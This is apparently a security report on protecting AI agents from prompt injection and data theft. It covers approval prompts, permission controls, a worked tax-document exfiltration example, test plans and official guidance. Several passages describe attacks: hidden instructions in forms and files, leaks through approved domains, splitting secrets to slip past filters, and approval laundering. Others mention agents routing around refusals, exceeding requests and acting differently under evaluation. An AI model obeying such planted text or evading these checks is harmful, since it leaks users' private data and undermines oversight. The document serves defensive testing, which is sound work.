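Research on approval gives little reason to expect a high value of *n*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had chosen a mode that allows everything. Some users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effects. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains. The reports don't show how many bad actions users caught, so they are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails.

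The wording of approval prompts is as important as their number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the prompts people see most often in real products contain the least information, usually a single line with the raw command. A prompt that asks only whether to allow an action gives the user little to base a decision on.

Even a detailed approval prompt may not help if it leaves out the evidence of an attack. A message that sends a spreadsheet to an accountant looks fine unless the user knows that the accountant's address came from a stranger's email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier work finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them. It also cites research on "approval laundering", in which the agent carries out a different action from the one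 the user approved. To prevent that, software has to use exactly the recipient, text and attachments it displayed, and ask again if any of them changes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to act after a request is refused. Some participants had agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. The study suggests that approval prompts should say whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't. Sending private data to a stranger can't be undone, so it would need the stronger warning.

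The same study warns against reading repeated approvals as trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. This casts doubt on OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to start applying the user's general permission setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default, to new connections to health data. One reason it gave was that over 70% of those who had connected health data already let ChatGPT use it without asking each time. But those users may have been tired of the prompts rather than comfortable with the access. ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to someone.

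### Fewer requests

Companies have tried several ways to interrupt users less. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let the user approve an action once or for a longer period. A longer approval also covers any actions that an injected instruction triggers later in that period. Microsoft's experimental FIDES asks for approval only when the labels on the data conflict with the action, so each request comes with a specific reason.

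Anthropic relies more on automated checks. It introduced auto mode in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue, and a classifier now makes many of the decisions that users previously made. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* says that safety classifiers also guard its browser agent, but that the agent still has inherent risks, the biggest of which is prompt injection. Classifiers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

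*Reframing LLM Agent Security* identifies only one approach said to combine strong security with few interruptions, which is to screen actions by risk and ask the user to approve the dangerous ones. In May 2026, it found no product that did this. ChatGPT's low-risk setting and Claude's auto mode now both seem close. The claim still needs testing with real users under attack, because if a theft is misclassified as a routine message, the user loses their only chance to stop it.

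### The example assistant under each control

The table applies these controls one at a time to the assistant that reads a hostile email and tries to send out the user's tax documents.

| Control | Effect on the theft | What stays open | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-address rule | Blocks web addresses with tax data added | Email, and the choice among public addresses | Warnings or detours for pages the crawler hasn't seen |
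| Drafts only | Leaves the stolen documents in an unsent draft | Web requests, or a user who sends the draft unread | Sending every message by hand |
| Recipients from the user's own list | Stops email to the attacker | Web requests, or a listed contact whose account has been taken over | Adding each new contact |
| Cloud drive disconnected until needed | Keeps the files out of reach | Tax details in the mailbox or in memory | Reconnecting the drive for some tasks |
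| Project-only memory for tax work | None on a theft within one session, but keeps tax details out of other chats | Hostile text inside the project | Repeating facts ChatGPT knows elsewhere |
| Approval before sending | Gives the user a chance to refuse | A user who approves without noticing | An interruption for each message |
| Lockdown Mode on a personal account | Blocks live web requests and many app actions | False answers and planted memories | Most of what the assistant is for |

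Some of these limits work better together. If the assistant can write freely to contacts on the user's list but must ask before writing to anyone else, most messages go out without a prompt. The user is asked only about new recipients, which is when they should look closely. Adding the public-address rule blocks the easiest way around the mail restriction. The user can still do nearly everything the assistant offered before, but replying to a stranger takes one more click.

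## Assurance for a particular deployment

A firm that has limited what its assistant can send and remember still has to check whether those limits work together. It cannot rely on a developer's score for this, because no developer has tested that firm's mix of connectors, permissions and stored memories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes securing agents as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share, and says that choices about memory and tool permissions can limit a weakness or make it worse.

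Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that a system is secure enough for a stated use. Suppose a firm wants to give the example assistant to 40 employees, whose work involves tax documents. The assistant can write freely to anyone on a contact list, must ask before writing to anyone else, and loads only web addresses that are already public.

### Listing the routes and ruling out leaks

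The firm starts by listing every source of outside text, every private store and every outbound channel. For the example assistant, this gives the 27 routes counted earlier. The list of stores should include credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to count API keys, logged-in sessions and OAuth grants (which let one service act in a user's account on another) as part of an agent's "blast radius", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

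The ownership of approved web domains needs checking, because a domain can be on the approved list and still send data to the wrong people. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. As the technology publisher O'Reilly describes it, the researchers put instructions in a contact form, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked it to process the enquiry. Customer records then went to a domain on Salesforce's approved list. The domain had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Regular ownership checks on approved domains would have closed this channel.

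Checking who owns a destination is not always enough. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that made Claude Cowork send out confidential files from a folder on the user's computer. The files went out through Anthropic's API, which the sandbox allowed. To stop this, the sandbox would have had to check whose account was receiving them.

For each tool, the firm then asks what a stranger could do with it. David C advises assuming that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The O'Reilly article recommends sorting actions by their worst outcome and putting a fixed rule in front of the dangerous ones. For example, if a fooled agent proposes paying a $1.2 million invoice, software with a $50,000 limit will still reject it. The rule works only if the request gives the amount and payee in separate fields, because ordinary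 software can't reliably check prose.

The firm can now write down the leaks that must never happen, in a form that a tester can check:

- Nothing from the tax folder reaches anyone except the user and the accountant.
- No password or security code leaves the firm.
- Nothing from memory appears in a web address or a search query.
- A stranger's text never changes what the assistant does in a later session.

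The firm can find two faults in the planned settings just by writing these rules, before anyone runs a test. The assistant can write freely to every listed contact, so it could send the tax folder to a supplier. The third rule may be broken even without an attack, because some assistants, including ChatGPT, can draw on private information when they search the web. The firm has to tighten the settings or accept weaker rules.

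The next step is to remove access the assistant doesn't need. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. It also warns against checking permissions only when a system starts up. David C cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this principle, the assistant would lose access to the cloud drive while it summarised strangers' mail.

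### A test plan for the example assistant

The firm sets up a spare account with the same settings as the real ones and fills it with invented documents, emails and memories. Each private store contains a different canary token, a string that appears nowhere else, so a tester who finds one knows which store it came from. The documents should look real, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

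The tester plays the attacker, with a mailbox and a web server to receive stolen data. As in *Silent Egress*, the tester records every message and request that arrives instead of relying on the assistant's answers. Lan and colleagues found that splitting a secret across several requests lowered the leakage measured in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters. The tester therefore has to combine all the requests from a run before searching them for markers.

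Even this would miss an attack like ZombieAgent, which sent data through its choice of links. Any request to the tester's server, with or without a marker, should count as a failure if the user's task doesn't explain it. The tester's server also records requests from hosted assistants, which the firm can't see on its own network. The server should keep recording for some time after each conversation, since one of the ReLeak attacks sent its data up to eight minutes later.

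| Test | Where the planted text is | Marked data | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Nowhere, because the tester orders the forbidden action directly | Tax folder, memory | The software carries out the action |
| Theft in one session | Email, web page or shared document | Mailbox, tax folder, memory | A marker or an unexplained request reaches the tester |
| Theft across sessions | Web page read in an earlier session | Tax folder opened in a later one | The same, or a later action that follows the planted text |
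| Trusted sender | Email from a listed contact's account | Tax folder | The contact receives a marker |
| No attacker | Nowhere | Password inside a document the user wants to forward | The recipient gets the password |
| Approval | Email that leads to a request to send a file | Tax folder | The employee approves the request |
| Ordinary work | Nowhere | None needed | The assistant can't finish the task |

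The first test takes the least effort and gives the most certain result. It assumes the attacker fully controls the model and checks only whether the software blocks the request. If the firm can't call the tools itself, the tester can openly ask the assistant to load a new web address that contains a marker. If the model declines, the request never reaches the software, so the tester learns nothing about the software's rule.

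The test across sessions needs two versions, one with a nearly empty memory and one with months of ordinary material, because other memories weakened the attacks in *MemoryDojo* but not in *Trojan Hippo Bench*.

The approval test measures the share of harmful requests that users refuse, which system cards leave out. It resembles the simulated phishing emails that many companies send to their staff. If 12 of the 40 employees approve the request, the firm knows that approval would have failed 30% of the time for that attack, and can decide whether to rely on approval.

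### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester runs one kind of attack n times and nothing leaks. If every run has the same independent chance p of a leak, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

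Anthropic's test found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. By the rule of three, the approximate 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 3/129, or about 2.3%. This bound holds only if the 129 scenarios are independent and representative of the ones that matter. A rate of 2.3% per attack would be serious for a firm, because 100 independent attacks would have about a 90% chance of causing at least one theft.

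If the firm tries each of its 27 routes 20 times without a leak, it has 540 clean runs, and 3/540 gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the average leak rate across routes. For any single route, the bound from 20 runs is about 14%. A route that leaks 10% of the time has a 12% chance of producing 20 clean runs. Lowering the bound to 1% for every route takes 299 clean runs per route, or 8,073 in all. Removing one outbound channel would also reduce the number of test runs needed to 5,382.

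The bound describes attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the tests, but an attacker doesn't draw at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible hostile emails, of which 5 always work and 995 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, and a tester who tries 129 random emails has a 52% chance of finding no leak. The bound of 2.3% is correct in that case, since the true average is below it. But an attacker who tries the emails one by one will find a working one after about 167 attempts on average, and sooner if they can learn from the failures. They can then use that email on all 40 employees, and it will work every time.

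The firm therefore also needs testers who adapt their attacks, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*. If an adaptive tester finds nothing, the firm can't apply the 3/n bound, because the attempts are neither independent nor random. It can only record how many hours the tester spent, how experienced they were, and what access to the system they had.

People from outside the firm are better suited to this work because they don't share its assumptions about how the assistant behaves. VentureBeat recommends an independent red team before any production use and suggests checking the supplier's claims against its results for 30 days before expanding. Outside tests can also fill gaps in a supplier's report. The testing company Promptfoo found that the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns, and OpenAI had published no comparable figure. Jailbreaks are a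 different problem from injected instructions, so these figures are only weak evidence about data theft.

The joint guidance from the five countries warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is fair for tests of the model but too pessimistic about the rules around it, because a recipient list that blocks messages to every unlisted address will do so however well the attacker's email is written. It is sensible to rely on such rules to prevent the most serious leaks and to use statistical tests for the rest.

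### After the assistant goes into use

Changing the model, a connector or a memory setting makes the earlier results out of date, so the 540 clean runs of the old system don't count towards n for the new one. After a small change, the firm can repeat a fixed set of tests automatically. A new connector needs new tests, mostly of routes that combine it with parts the assistant already had. A new model also needs new adaptive tests, because fixed attacks become outdated.

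The firm has to know that a change has happened, which is harder with a hosted product, but it can at least control the changes it makes itself. McKerchar suggests letting the agent propose new tools and having a person review and approve each one before it takes effect. If an agent can install tools by itself, a single injection could permanently extend what the agent can do.

Monitoring can catch attacks that the tests missed. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and watching for failed calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. McKerchar would treat every write to memory as a security event. The firm can also leave a few marked documents in employees' real folders. Nobody has a reason to send these documents anywhere, so a marker in outgoing traffic is a strong sign of theft. The logs will also contain private data, and the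 agent should not be able to edit them.

A year without incidents is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. O'Reilly's article describes how each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. The firm can't apply the 3/n bound, because n would have to be the number of attacks the assistant read, which the firm doesn't know. Even if that number was zero, the assistant may read attacks in future, since a Google study that McKerchar cites found a 32% rise in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026.

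The firm should write and rehearse its response before an incident. If a marked tax document turns up outside the firm, the steps for the example assistant are:

1. Stop the assistant and cut its network access, including its connection to the model.
2. Revoke its access at the mail and cloud services, end its open sessions, and replace any passwords or keys it could read.
3. Copy the logs and the memory store, so that investigators can see what the assistant read and where it sent data.
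4. Remove the planted text from memory, with any summaries or later entries that came from it, or restore a copy of the memory from before the attack.
5. Delete or quarantine the original email, page or file, and any old chats from which the assistant could rebuild the memory.
6. Repeat the test that matches the attack before turning the assistant back on.

Step 4 is the hardest, because the planted text may have multiplied, as it did in *MemoryDojo*. Restoring a dated backup is safer if the firm can work out when the text first arrived. If the assistant doesn't let its owner list, date and restore memories, the only option may be to erase them all.

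### What official guidance asks for

Most of these steps appear in government advice from the past year. The joint guidance recommends minimal privileges, threat modelling, red teaming, detailed logs, regular reviews by outsiders, rehearsed incident response and a way to return to an earlier version. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A firm that followed this literally would keep the example assistant away from tax documents.

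The NCSC has been somewhat more flexible. In May 2026 it advised that an agent is not ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On August 20, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unintended actions, it issued interim advice that organisations should decide how much autonomy a task needs, then add controls as the risk rises. For riskier uses, these controls include blocking network connections by default and giving the agent short-lived credentials.

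In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published a request for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents. It named hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of what an agent does, as one of the dangers. The federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, and the centre has a new name to match.

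NIST's newest document on the subject, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), was released as a draft on November 9 and is open for comment until December 18. It classifies attacks and defenses, and NIST says it focuses on attacks on agents. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) followed a series of incidents with agents in training and testing. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though the three US agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The theft of the tax documents would fall outside this definition because the agent obeyed a hostile email, but the advice on strict network lists, evidence and drills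 is still useful for such a theft.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks to applications built on language models. The five countries' agencies caution that this list may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which the agencies suggest as a resource. A firm can compare such a list with its own inventory to look for gaps, but it can't tell from the list which risks its own settings allow.

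None of these documents is law. The American practices are explicitly voluntary, and the NCSC plans to replace its August advice with formal guidance. The NCSC also points to a European standard for the security of AI systems, ETSI EN 304 223. Such a standard binds a company only when a law or contract requires it, so a buyer can write it into a supplier's contract. The firm's existing legal duties still apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires appropriate security for personal data and regular testing of that security, whether a person or an agent handles the data.

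There is little evidence that following the guidance reduces attacks. Neither the joint guidance nor David C's post compares organisations that took the advice with others that didn't. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC expects effective practices to change as evidence develops. The joint guidance recommends strict limits on access and filters for malicious instructions, but the controlled experiments described earlier support the limits much better than the filters. David C also warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A firm short of time should therefore start with the limits that software enforces.

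### What to ask a supplier

Some of the evidence a firm needs can come only from the supplier. In February 2026, VentureBeat advised buyers to ask for attack success rates in each setting and over repeated attempts, and to treat missing figures as a risk. It also suggested asking under what conditions the supplier's own safety argument would stop holding. The tests and incidents described earlier suggest more questions:

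- Did the attackers adapt to the safeguards in the product on sale, or did the supplier reuse attacks developed against an older model?
- How much legitimate work did the safeguards block in the same test?
- Can the product pass a request to a different model, and how does that model score?
- Has anyone tested text that enters memory in one session and takes effect in another?
- Which outside addresses can the product contact, and can the customer see a record of those requests?
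- Will the supplier give notice before it changes the model, the memory system or a default permission?
- Can the customer export, date and fully delete memories, including entries derived from others?

A supplier may also point to its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Bounties attract testers whom the deploying firm could never afford to hire. But the researchers choose what to examine, and they test the general product rather than one firm's connectors and permissions. A bounty with no recent reports may mean that the product is hard to attack or that few people have tried. A firm can usefully ask whether the scheme pays for reports of data theft through injected instructions and how long repairs take, since the fix for ZombieAgent took nearly three months. A firm that needs protection sooner must be able to disconnect the affected account itself, which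 it can do in response to a flaw only if it learns of it.
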